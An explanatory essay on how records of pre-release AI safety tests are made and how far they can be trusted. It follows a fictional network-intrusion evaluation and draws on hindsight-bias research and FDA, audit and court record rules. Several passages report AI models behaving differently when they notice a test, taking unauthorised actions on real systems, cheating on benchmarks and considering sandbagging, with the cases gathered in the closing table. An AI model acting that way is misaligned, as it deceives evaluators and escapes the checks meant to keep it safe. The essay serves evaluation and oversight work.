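# Records of pre-release AI safety testing: how they are made and how far they can be trusted

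## What counts as a record of a safety evaluation

AI developers test a new model for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before they release it. They check, for instance, whether the model can break into a computer network, would help a novice make a pathogen, or lies to the people it works for. A safety evaluation is a test of this kind, run to inform a decision such as release. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR explains in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The developer fixes what it can, tests again, and then decides whether to release the model.

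Much pre-release safety testing happens inside the company developing the AI, so anyone who later wants to know what the tests found has to rely on the documents and files from the testing. Both a log of several gigabytes and a single sentence in a public report count as records of an evaluation. How far a reader can trust a record depends largely on how it was made.

### One evaluation from plan to publication

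The test described here is fictional, but real tests follow the same stages. Several of these stages appear in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for models that could cause severe harm.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its next model can break into computer systems without human help. Its staff write 200 tasks, each a small simulated network with a security flaw and a secret string of characters hidden behind it. The model solves a task if it produces the string.

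The first document is the plan. It lists the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts at each task (five) and the result that would count as a warning, which the staff set at "50% success". OpenAI uses the term "indicative threshold" for a score, fixed in advance, at which a model may have reached a dangerous capability. The plan records the choices but few of the reasons for them. The staff in the example drafted 240 tasks and threw out 40 after a pilot, but the plan doesn't mention those 40. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting format based on a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice. The format covers only what is likely to appear in published material, so it leaves pilot runs and commitments made before the run to separate documents.

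Next the staff choose what to test. A model in training exists as a series of checkpoints (saved versions of its weights), and each can run with different safeguards switched on. OpenAI tests for dangerous capability on a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, since refusals would hide what the model can do. This stage leaves an entry in a register of models, with an identifier and a date. Later documents tend to give only a product name, which can cover versions that behave very differently. The name "GPT-6.2 Astra", for example, applies to several variants of one OpenAI checkpoint in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, asked the variants for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. An early variant with the biological classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous requests) turned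 off refused 2.1% of the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, also with the classifiers off, that refused all of them.

The next step is the run, one execution of the evaluation on one model in one configuration. The model makes 1,000 attempts through a harness, the software that presents the tasks, gives the model its tools and collects its answers. The harness writes a run log, a file with the configuration, scores, errors and a transcript of each attempt (the full sequence of inputs, outputs and tool calls). Twelve of the simulated networks fail to start, so 60 attempts end in an error before the model has done anything. The run log is more detailed than any later document, but it has gaps. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by default keeps the raw request and response for only the first few calls to a model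 and for calls that fail, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. Harnesses also don't record engineers' conversations about whether to restart a run.

Scoring reduces each transcript to a 1 or a 0. A program looks for the secret string and counts 385 successes. A reviewer who reads a selection of the transcripts finds nine in which the model read the string from a file that an engineer had left in place. She changes those scores to failures, which leaves 376. In the scores, an attempt that broke into the network but ran out of time looks the same as one that got nowhere. The nine corrected scores also look like any other failure, unless the software keeps a history of changes. UK AISI provides an editing function that preserves the original score and has fields for who changed it and why.

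Aggregation turns the scores into one figure, and here the example has at least four candidates.

| | Crashed tasks left out | Crashed tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 376 of 940 = 40.0% | 376 of 1,000 = 37.6% |
| Share of tasks solved at least once | 110 of 188 = 58.5% | 110 of 200 = 55.0% |

All four figures are correct. Two lie below the warning level and two above it, and the plan's phrase "50% success" fits any of them. The analyst picks 40%. Real reports involve similar choices. SecureBio, for example, leaves refused answers out of its biology knowledge scores, and warns that the scores therefore describe the questions the model answered, not the help a user would get with the safeguards on. Tools make it easy to reduce logs in different ways. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* has functions that turn logs into a table with one row per message,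 per item tested, or per log.

The analyst's figure goes into a report for the decision-makers. At OpenAI this is the Capabilities Report, which contains the results and any observations that should affect how readers interpret them. In the example, the report is two pages long. It gives the result as 40%, against a threshold of 50%, and includes a footnote on the crashed networks. It does not mention the nine corrections or the other ways of counting.

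For approval, OpenAI gives the Capabilities Report to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper testing. The group also recommends safeguards and whether to deploy the model, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject those recommendations. The group's finding on capability can differ from the score because the framework allows for "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so the written reasons are important. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning. In the fictional company, one committee member wants the twelve crashed tasks run again before release, but the minutes read only "approved". A model can also go through review more than once. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company requires a safety review before a model moves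 from research to use by its own staff, and another before it goes to the public.

The last record is the system card, the public report that a developer issues about a model, including selected safety results. In the example, the card describes the evaluation in one sentence: "The model solved 40% of tasks in our network-intrusion evaluation, below our threshold." The model solved 110 of the 200 tasks at least once, but a reader of the card would probably suppose that it solved only 80. Reuel and colleagues argue that results on almost every benchmark in use are similarly reduced to a model, a test and a score. They trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, to the accuracy on one subdivision of one version of that set.

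### Four layers of record

Apart from the plan and the checkpoint entry, which come before the results, these documents fall into four layers.

| Layer | What it holds in the example | Who relies on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Run log | Configuration, 1,000 attempts with their transcripts and scores, 60 errors | The developer's analysts, auditors |
| Analysis record | Scripts, the nine corrections, the treatment of the crashed tasks, the 40% | The release committee (through a summary), auditors |
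| Decision record | The finding on the threshold, the reasons, who approved and when | Regulators, courts, the company's board |
| Public report | One sentence | The public, customers, outside researchers |

A reader can check a layer properly only against the layers beneath it. The release committee could have caught the analyst's choice of 40% by asking for the analysis record, and an auditor with the run log could recompute all four figures. A member of the public can do neither. Auditors therefore ask for the lower layers. In NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), a US government report on AI accountability, the accounting firm PwC says an audit requires, among other things, the results of testing throughout development and the design and results of any later recalibration. A regulator checking whether a company kept to its own policy, or a court establishing what the company knew on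 the day of release, would probably start from the decision record and work down.

The public records are mainly of two types, model cards and system cards, though developers do not use the names consistently. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document that accompanies a trained model and gives its intended uses and measured performance. A system card covers the product as people will use it, including its safeguards, and has become the main place to report safety results for the largest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log, a safety overview, and sections on training data, internal deployment, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Google splits the material between two documents. Its Gemini 4 Argon came with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report, by Zvi Mowshowitz's count in *Gemini 4 Argon*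 (2026). Despite their length, Mowshowitz complains that he could not work out what some of the scores meant.

A long public report can still leave out much of the underlying record. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) as a public summary of an internal report, which contains further details that might help attackers. The internal report informed the decision to release the model. There are good reasons to withhold such details, and OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes, but outsiders cannot tell from the card alone whether the summary is fair.

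*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes narrowing the gap between the layers by having software fill in the card. Each time engineers build or deploy a system, automated jobs would copy the model version, evaluation results and safeguard settings from the registers where they are already stored. Readers could then compare one edition of the card with the next line by line. This would remove copying errors and stale entries, but it would not have helped with the 40% figure, which was already in the analysis.

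### A faithful record and a valid test

A record is reliable if a later reader can trust it to describe the test faithfully. This is separate from validity, which is whether the test measures what its users take it to measure.

A record of a safety test can be accurate even when the test is flawed. OpenAI stopped relying on OPQA, an older test of a model's ability to speed up AI research, partly because a review found that some of its problems could not be solved under the test conditions. Even if every transcript in an OPQA log were genuine and every failure correctly scored, the total would still understate the model's ability. A similar problem arises when a model notices that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, which evaluators told NPR is a growing worry. Even an accurate transcript is then a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

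Suppose instead that the 200 network tasks were excellent, outside experts had checked each one, and all the networks started. Two years later, all that remains is a slide with a product name and "40%". However good the test was, nobody can now establish which checkpoint was tested, how many attempts the model had, or what the 40% is a percentage of.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) graded 20 evaluation reports on frontier models by how thoroughly they described the evaluations, not by how well the evaluations were done. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine components, including the method, the auditors' access to the model and conflicts of interest. A report could earn full marks for review by admitting that nobody had reviewed the work and justifying this. The researchers also point out that a rigorous evaluation can mislead if its authors report it selectively.

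It usually takes a faithful record to find out that a test was bad or that a run went wrong, and an unreliable record also hides a test's merits. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because the earlier evaluations had been wrongly configured. Such an error is far easier to trace with a record of the settings used.

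### Six properties of a reliable record

Six properties bear on whether a record is faithful. Timing is how soon after the event a person or instrument that observed it made the record. A contemporaneous record is made during the event or promptly after it, while a retrospective account is put together later from memory, surviving records or both, by people who already know the outcome. Content is whether the record includes the details another person would need to understand and repeat the test; 96.5% of the published results that Reuel and colleagues collected lack at least one basic setting of this kind. Identity is whether the record specifies the exact model and configuration tested and links that model to the one the developer released. Completeness is whether the record covers every run and every change of plan, including runs with unwelcome results. Protection against alteration is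 whether a reader could detect later changes to the record. Proof of execution is whether anything beyond the developer's word shows that the test ran as described.

Hashes help both to establish identity and to protect against alteration. A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits, whether the input is one word or a terabyte of model weights. The same input always gives the same value, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Some files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than possible values. But SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible values, and nobody has yet found two files that share one. Nor does anybody know a practical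 way to construct a second file that matches the hash of a given one. An engineer who notes the hash of a run log on the day of the test can compute it again years later and, if the two values agree, treat the file as unchanged. This works only if nobody could have replaced the noted value in the meantime, and it does not show that the log was accurate to begin with.

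## Records made at the time and accounts written afterwards

A contemporaneous record is made during an event or promptly after it, by a person or instrument that observed the event. A harness that saves a model's tool calls as they happen makes a contemporaneous record, and so does an engineer who notes why she has just restarted the harness. A manager who hears about the restart from a colleague and writes it down at once has a contemporaneous record of the conversation, but not of the restart. Anything composed later is a retrospective account, even if its writer works entirely from surviving records.

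As time passes, a writer forgets details and learns things that may change how she sees the event. In a safety evaluation, she is likely to learn the final score, whether it crossed the warning level, whether the company released the model and whether anybody came to harm. A record made "promptly" can reasonably mean one written before she learns any of this, while her memory is still fresh, rather than one written within a fixed number of hours. An engineer who describes a crash in the evening, before anyone has added up the scores, may give a better account than one who writes within the hour but has already seen the total.

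### Cases in between

Suppose an engineer in the fictional network-intrusion test restarts the harness at 3 p.m. and writes down her reasons at 8 p.m. Her notes are contemporaneous, since she made the decision herself and nobody has yet computed a score. She should still mark them 8 p.m., because a reader may want to know about the five-hour delay.

A month later, an analyst summarises the run log. The log is a contemporaneous record of the run, but the summary is a retrospective account of it, because the analyst chose what to include after seeing the results. The summary can also be a contemporaneous record of the analyst's work. If she writes "I left out the twelve crashed tasks" as she leaves them out, that sentence is good evidence of how she reached the 40% figure. So whether a document is contemporaneous depends on which event the reader wants to know about.

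Backfilled forms are more troublesome. Suppose company policy requires a reviewer to sign a form each day she reads transcripts. She forgets for two weeks, then fills in ten forms on the morning of the release meeting and gives each the date she should have signed it. Everything else on the forms may be true, but the false dates hide that she wrote them from memory, after she knew the model's score. If she had dated them that morning, they would be honest late entries.

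A shared online document can mix records made at the time with accounts written afterwards, even within one paragraph. A team may go on editing its notes on an evaluation for a year. If the software shows only the latest version, a reader cannot tell which sentences date from the test and which from after the release. With the edit history, the reader can date each sentence.

### Forgetting and hindsight

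A year after the fictional test, the reviewer who corrected the nine scores will probably remember the leftover file that led her to correct them. An auditor would also need to know which nine attempts she changed, how many transcripts she read to find them, and whether she looked for the same problem in the rest, but she is much less likely to remember those details.

Knowing the outcome can distort an account even when the writer's memory is good. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The evidence comes from outside AI, beginning with experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted 2003), students read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One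 group read only the passage and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. The added sentence was false for three of these four groups.

English-speaking students who did not know the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%. Those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False endings also raised estimates. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among students who did not know the ending. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four different events, and made 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

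The ending students were told also changed which facts they thought were important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In a Hebrew-speaking class, students who did not know the ending rated its relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale. Those told of a British victory rated it at 5.78, and those told of a Gurkha victory at 4.11. Someone writing an account of testing also has to decide which facts to include, and later events may affect that choice. If somebody uses the fictional model to break into a hospital's network, the leftover file may look like an early sign that the model searches for shortcuts. If nothing happens, the writer may see the file as housekeeping and leave it out.

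Fischhoff then tested whether people could ignore an outcome they had been told. He told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher, on average, than those of students who had never been told one. He asked another class to guess how students who did not know the outcome had answered, and found a gap of 8.7 points. Neither gap was significantly smaller than the original 10.8 points.

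An earlier study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, summarised in the 1975 paper, comes closest to the situation of a safety team looking back. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the researchers asked them to recall their estimates. Participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. The researchers could show this only because they had the original answers. A release committee that later wants to know how worried it was when it made its decision needs an estimate written down at the time.

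Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists one success and two failures. In 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on setting the outcome aside with 890 people and found a clear effect, d = 0.60. (d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of individual answers.) Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference in their main test and only a small effect, d = 0.12, when they pooled all the comparisons. In an earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to a d of about 0.35 if the groups are of equal size. The bias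 is probably real but modest on average, and its size varies a good deal with the task.

Fischhoff's percentages don't apply directly to a safety team. His students read about wars they had no part in, while engineers know their field and remember their own work, and Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with the task changes the size of hindsight bias. The finding applies in a weaker form to the parts of an account that depend on judgment: what the team expected, how alarming a transcript seemed, and why the committee approved the release. It doesn't apply to a list of tool calls that a harness saved during the run.

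### Motives that arise after release

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham thought that hindsight bias probably comes mainly from the way people process information, not from a wish to look good. Honest people are therefore subject to it too. After a release, people may also have new reasons to slant their accounts.

Suppose the break-in at the hospital happens six months after the fictional company's release, and lawyers are now asking questions. The committee member who wanted the twelve crashed tasks run again remembers objecting firmly. The chair remembers a passing remark that she did not press. Each would be better off if their own version were true, though both may be sincere. A single line in the minutes, written before anyone had a stake in the answer, would have settled how firmly she objected.

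Medicine has long faced this problem, because doctors sometimes add to a patient's notes after a complaint. Physicians Practice, a trade publication for doctors, advises them to add a late note only when it serves the patient's care. It warns that defensive entries can cast doubt on the writer's motives and the record's credibility. *Altered Records*, from the LSU Law Center, says that even a trivial alteration puts the validity of the whole record in question, and that others will take an innocent loss of a few pages for a cover-up. A developer that edits its old test notes without saying so runs the same risk, even if every edit is correct.

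### The study of patients' diaries

People do not always write things down promptly when told to. The best-known measurement of this comes from medical research, where patients often keep diaries of symptoms such as pain. As Stone, Shiffman and colleagues (2002) explain in *Patient non-compliance with paper diaries*, researchers adopted diaries because patients' later recollections were unreliable. The diaries help only if patients fill them in on time.

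Stone and colleagues asked patients with chronic pain to rate their pain three times a day, at set times, for 21 days. Forty patients had a paper diary in a binder and wrote on each card the time they filled it in. A sensor hidden in the binder recorded when the binder was open. Another forty had an electronic diary that recorded the time of each entry automatically.

| | Share of assigned times |
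|---|---|
| Paper diary, according to the times patients wrote (within 15 minutes) | 90% |
| Paper diary, according to the sensor (within 15 minutes) | 11% |
| Paper diary, according to the sensor (within 45 minutes) | 20% |
| Electronic diary | 94% |

Most of these figures also appear in the team's longer report, *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003). The figure for the wider window comes from PharmaVoice, a trade magazine. The patients did not open the binder on 32% of days, yet they handed in cards for more than 90% of the assigned times on those days. They must have filled in those cards on other days, either from memory or in advance.

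The gap between 90% and 11% is strong evidence about written times, because it compares what patients claimed with what the sensor recorded for the same patients. The comparison with the electronic diary is weaker. That diary had several features meant to improve compliance, so we can't tell from its 94% compliance how much automatic dating achieves by itself. Stone and colleagues also declared that three of the five of them had positions at invivodata, which provides electronic diaries for clinical trials and supported the study in kind. The study showed that patients had not made the late pain ratings when they claimed to, but it did not test whether those ratings were wrong.

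Automatic timestamps show how late people make their entries, even though they don't make people prompt. In *mHealth and wearable technology should replace motor diaries to track motor fluctuations*, researchers gave 34 people with Parkinson's disease an electronic diary with an entry for every half hour. The 18 more diligent participants made their entries about an hour late on average. Another group of 15 took more than four hours. Because the software logged each use, the researchers could see these delays and decide how far to trust each entry.

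Patients at home differ from staff whose job includes keeping records, so the study's 79-point gap is not an estimate of how much of a developer's paperwork is false. The study has little bearing on run logs, which the harness writes automatically during the run. It is more relevant to what people enter by hand, such as reviewers' sign-offs, checklists of safeguard settings and the reasons for restarting a run. A date typed on such a form shows only when the writer claims to have filled it in. The time the software saved the form is better evidence, and a timestamp from an outside party is better still.

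### Rules in older fields

Laboratories, auditors and courts had rules about recording events promptly long before anyone tested AI models. These rules show what institutions with long experience of bad records have chosen to require, but they are not experimental evidence that records made at the time are more accurate.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had good laboratory practice rules since the 1970s for the laboratory and animal studies that support applications to sell drugs and other products. One rule, 21 CFR 58.130 (as reproduced by CustomsMobile), requires staff to record data "directly, promptly, and legibly in ink". They must date each entry on the day they make it and sign or initial it. Anyone who changes an entry must leave the original readable, give a reason, and date and sign the change. Automated systems are exempt from the ink requirement, but the laboratory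 must still identify who was responsible for the input and preserve the original of any changed value.

FDA inspectors often sum up such requirements with the acronym ALCOA. In the agency's 2018 guidance on data integrity in drug manufacturing, it stands for data that should be attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original or a true copy, and accurate. A note reading "re-ran the crashed ones, all fine", saved under an account shared by the whole evaluation team, would not be attributable, and a reader could not check its accuracy. The guidance also forbids staff to write data on scraps of paper that they throw away after copying the figures into a notebook. Nobody could then check the copy against the original. Part 11 Solutions' *Data Integrity and Compliance FDA Guidance* restates the agency's principles as questions for a company, including whether staff document activities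 as they perform them and whether changes are recorded.

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, is perhaps the closest match to AI evaluation. Its section on technical records requires a laboratory to record original observations, data and calculations when it makes them, and to link them to the specific task. The records must contain enough information to repeat the work under conditions as close as possible to the original. If staff amend a record, the laboratory must keep both versions, with the date, the nature of the change and the person responsible. Because the standard covers calculations, a laboratory that followed it would have a record of how the analyst got from 1,000 attempts to 40%, dated the day she did the calculation.

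AS 1215, the audit documentation standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, sets a date by which a financial auditor's file must be complete. After that date the auditor may add material but not remove any, and each addition must show when and why it was added and who prepared it. If the file contains no sign that the auditor carried out a procedure, her spoken assurance is not enough to establish that she did, though it can help to explain other written evidence. Developers could adopt this rule almost unchanged by completing the file before the release decision or soon after it, and only adding to it from then on.

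US courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) makes an exception for business records that meet several conditions, of which promptness is only one. Somebody with knowledge of the event must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time. The organisation must have kept it in the course of a regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A qualified witness or a certificate must establish all this, and the other side can still have the record excluded by showing that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy. The rationale for the exception is that people take care over records they make routinely and depend on in their work.

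In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to admit a train driver's statement about an accident, although he had made it only two days afterwards. His train had hit a car at a level crossing in Massachusetts on the night of 25 December 1940, injuring Hoffman and killing his wife. The driver gave the signed statement to a railway official and a representative of the state's utilities commission, and died before the trial. The railway offered the statement in its own defence and argued that it took such statements routinely. The statement was a contemporaneous record by most standards, but the Court ruled that the business-records law of the time did not cover it. Payrolls and bills of lading help a company run its business, the Court reasoned, while the main use of an accident report like this was "in litigating, not in railroading".

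The same question could arise about a safety evaluation if the fictional company's lawyers wrote a memo two days after the run, explaining why the result does not count as a warning, and filed it in case somebody sued. The memo would be as prompt as the driver's statement and have the same weakness. The two-page report that the release committee used is closer to a payroll, because the company relied on it to make a decision. Its writers may still have wanted the release to go ahead, so a reader should ask who stood to gain from each statement in it. For example, an admission that the twelve networks failed deserves more trust than a reassurance that the failures did not matter.

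### When early records are not better

For some purposes there are strong reasons to prefer records made at the time, but these records can still be wrong. The program in the fictional test credited the model with 385 successes within seconds of the attempts, and nine of them were not break-ins. If somebody enters the wrong model name in the configuration, the harness will copy it into every record as the run proceeds.

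A record can also begin too late to capture the choices that matter. Colgin (2018), in *Invisible Ink in GLP and GCP Research*, describes this in flow cytometry, a technique for measuring large numbers of cells. Scientists set boundaries, called gates, that determine which cells they analyse, and they can move the gates by hand. The instrument may have no function for logging changes, or the laboratory may not have switched it on. In other cases, the instrument logs only the gates that the scientist saves. Colgin parodies this attitude as "It's not data until I say it's data!" An engineer who tries five prompts in a scratch session and saves a log only for the sixth does much the same thing, even though her log was made at the time and is accurate as far as it goes.

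Sometimes nobody reads the record. The harness in the example saved 1,000 attempts, and the reviewer read a selection of them. If the model did something alarming in one of the others, the company has had an accurate record of it since the day of the test without knowing about it. A court asking what the company knew would need evidence of who opened which transcripts. People also write some records purely for show. A line such as "the team carefully considered all risks", typed during the release meeting, was made at the time but contains almost no information.

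Later analysis can reveal things that everybody missed. That is how people found the nine wrong scores and the configuration error that led OpenAI to revise its HealthBench results. Investigators of AI incidents have also used logs to reconstruct what agents did while nobody was watching. In these cases the later account is better than anything written on the day because its writers had time to compare runs and look for patterns, but they could do so only because people or software had saved the details earlier.

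A reader should normally prefer records made at the time for what the model received and produced, which settings were on, the order of events, and what people knew and expected. Accounts written afterwards are often better on causes, patterns across many runs, and what a result meant, provided that they identify the earlier records they rely on. Suppose a network fails and an engineer notes that day, "probably out of memory", but an investigation later traces the failure to a firewall setting. The investigation is the better source on the cause, but the note is better evidence of what the engineer believed, which explains why she restarted the run instead of changing the firewall.

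### How to mark a late entry

Even well-run teams sometimes forget to write something down. Adding the missing information late is usually better than leaving the gap, as long as no reader could mistake the addition for part of the original. The rules in medicine are similar to those for auditors. MedTraining's *Documentation and Error Correction for Laboratory Records*, a procedure for medical laboratories, requires staff to label anything they did not write down at the time as a late entry or an addendum and give it the current date and time. CGS Medicare (2016), a contractor that handles claims for the US public health insurance programme, also requires a clear label, along with a date and an author, and all the original content must remain. Its reviewers must ignore entries that break these rules, even if the doctor loses the payment. University of Arizona's *Correcting Errors in Source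 Documents* (2026) applies the same principle to corrections, requiring clinical trial staff to use a transparent method that preserves the original entry.

A late entry about a safety evaluation therefore needs a label, the date of writing, the date of the event, an author and a reason, and it should leave the original untouched. The research on memory and hindsight suggests adding two more details. The writer should say whether she is relying on memory or on a document, and what she already knew about the outcome when she wrote. In the fictional company, the committee member could have added this to the minutes:

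> This is a late entry, written on 20 August by M. Okafor, about the release meeting of 12 February. The minutes do not mention that I asked for the twelve crashed tasks to be rerun before release. I am adding this because the company is reviewing the decision. I am relying on my memory and on an email I sent that evening, which I have attached. I do not remember what the chair replied. When I wrote this, I knew about the break-in at the hospital.

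A sceptical reader may still doubt her, but can read the email, which dates from the evening of the meeting, and judge the rest as a six-month-old memory.

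## What to write down during testing

A team can avoid most late entries by deciding before a test what its software will save and what people will have to write themselves. Software can save the settings, all of the model's inputs and outputs, and the errors. It rarely saves the reasons for anything, so staff have to write those down.

### A log entry, line by line

The entry below comes from the fictional network-intrusion test. The upper part describes the whole run of 1,000 attempts, and the lower part describes one of them.

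```
RUN
purpose      final test
operator     R. Lindqvist
time         3 Feb 09:02 to 4 Feb 01:47 UTC
restarts     15:00, see operator's note of 20:00
model        checkpoint 41800, weights hash 9b1e44...
served by    internal cluster, 16-bit weights
safeguards   reduced-refusal version, classifiers off
harness      commit 4f2c9d1
tasks        network-intrusion set 2.1.0, 200 tasks
prompt       system prompt 7, full text attached
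sampling     temperature 1.0, reasoning effort high
tools        command line, Python
network      simulated only; outside access tested 09:01, blocked
limits       2 million tokens, 90 minutes per attempt

ATTEMPT
task         117, attempt 3 of 5
time         11:14:05 to 11:16:40
length       6 steps, 18,200 tokens
errors       none, no retries
transcript   complete, attached
grader       string match 1.3: success
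correction   4 Feb 16:20, A. Reyes: changed to failure.
             "Read the string from a leftover setup file."
counted      yes
```

The purpose line distinguishes this run from trial runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has a guide for outside evaluators called *Best Practice*. It recommends tagging every log as a debugging, development or final run. Without the tag, someone who finds fourteen logs in a folder two years later may not be able to tell which one produced the 40%.

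An investigator can use the operator's name to find out whom to ask, and the times to check whether the run overlapped with a known fault. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for companies that buy security tests, suggests a question for evaluators. If they discover in three months that a harness was misconfigured, can they tell a customer whether its runs used that configuration? They can if every log includes the time and the exact version of the code. The harness line gives that version as a commit, the identifier that the version-control system Git assigns to one saved state of a program.

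Later readers need the model line to check whether the company released the model it tested. The next line matters because the same weights can perform differently on different servers. The International Network warns that providers may offer different context lengths (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or store the weights at lower precision to save memory.

The safeguards and network fields show what the model was free to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two sets of incidents in which the company's models took unauthorised actions on real systems during security tests. In both, the evaluators had deliberately switched off the cyber safeguards. In one set, the models reached the internet because an outside evaluator had misconfigured the test environment, while in the other UK AISI had intentionally given the model access. Without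 these two fields, a reader cannot tell whether containment failed or the model misused access it was meant to have.

The network setting in the configuration file needs to be checked before it is copied into the log. SC Media describes an OpenAI test, run with an outside evaluator, in which the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access when it did. A log copied from the intended settings would have repeated the mistake. The invented entry therefore includes the result of an attempt to connect, made a minute before the run. The attached prompt shows what the staff told the model, which may differ from both the intended setting and the result of that attempt.

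The log needs the version number of the task set, so that readers can tell which scores came before a repair. For example, the set could become version 2.1.1 once the staff remove the leftover file from task 117. The log also needs the full text of the prompt, because a name like "system prompt 7" is useless once somebody has deleted the file, and it needs everything else the model read. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents comply with harmful requests, error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which gave the model a clue that it was in a test. Researchers discovered this only later (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*).

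Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token (a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one). At zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, but the International Network notes that outputs still vary, partly because of how providers process requests in batches. A team that records the settings can repeat the test, but it still needs the original transcripts because a rerun may not reproduce them.

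A score means little without the limits set for the test, because they can decide which side of a threshold a model falls on. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the performance of cybersecurity agents rose log-linearly with the number of tokens they used, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of points. If the fictional model gained 12 points for each tenfold increase, its 40% at 2 million tokens would become 52% at 20 million, above the warning level of 50%.

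The length in the lower part of the entry is a warning sign, because six steps is very few for breaking into a network. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading successful attempts that are suspiciously short, as well as those that ended close to a limit. The reviewer in the example found nine false successes by reading a selection of transcripts. If every entry had included the length, she could have listed all the short successes and read those first.

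The record needs a line for retries because they can raise a score without anybody noticing. If the harness ran every failed attempt a second time and kept the better result, a model that succeeds 40% of the time would score 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6, assuming the two tries are independent). The last line records exclusions. For the 60 attempts on crashed networks, it would read "no, network failed to start", so a reader could calculate the percentage with or without them.

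### The Inspect format

Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, saves much of this automatically. Each log file has a section for the task and its version, the model, the code revision and the installed software packages. Other sections hold the generation settings, the results, the start and end times, and the number of tokens used. The record of each attempt, which Inspect calls a sample, contains the input, the target answer, the messages, the scores, any error and any limit that cut the attempt short. The file also has a status, which can mislead newcomers because "success" means that the run finished, even if the model failed every task.

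A team can add its own tags and metadata to record the operator's name, the safeguards and the purpose. By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response for only some model calls, and the team may want to change that. Keeping them all takes much more storage, because each call normally repeats the conversation so far. In an attempt of 100 equal steps, the raw requests add up to about 50 times the length of the transcript.

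Dubois and colleagues show how much context a reader needs even with a good log. They ran Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, ten times in Inspect. Before interpreting the logs, they described the scoring rule, the tools, the operating system and the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and said that there was no limit on time or number of actions. They also noted that they had told the agents they were solving cybersecurity tasks, but not that this was an evaluation. This detail may affect a model's behaviour, and a reader who has only the scores would have no reason to think of it.

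### What transcripts reveal

Kirgis and colleagues closely read hundreds of public logs, including some from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents across many benchmarks. They then checked their findings against reports from organisations that test frontier models, such as UK AISI and the nonprofit METR. The table lists some of the cases they collected.

| What the score showed | What the transcript showed |
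|---|---|
| The agent solved a hacking challenge | It had found the secret string in an online blog |
| The agent answered a web-research question | It had opened the benchmark's own dataset online |
| The agent fixed a bug | It had looked up the later, repaired version of the code |
| The agent failed | The model had refused to go on, or a tool had not worked |
| The model answered honestly | It had first considered doing badly on purpose |

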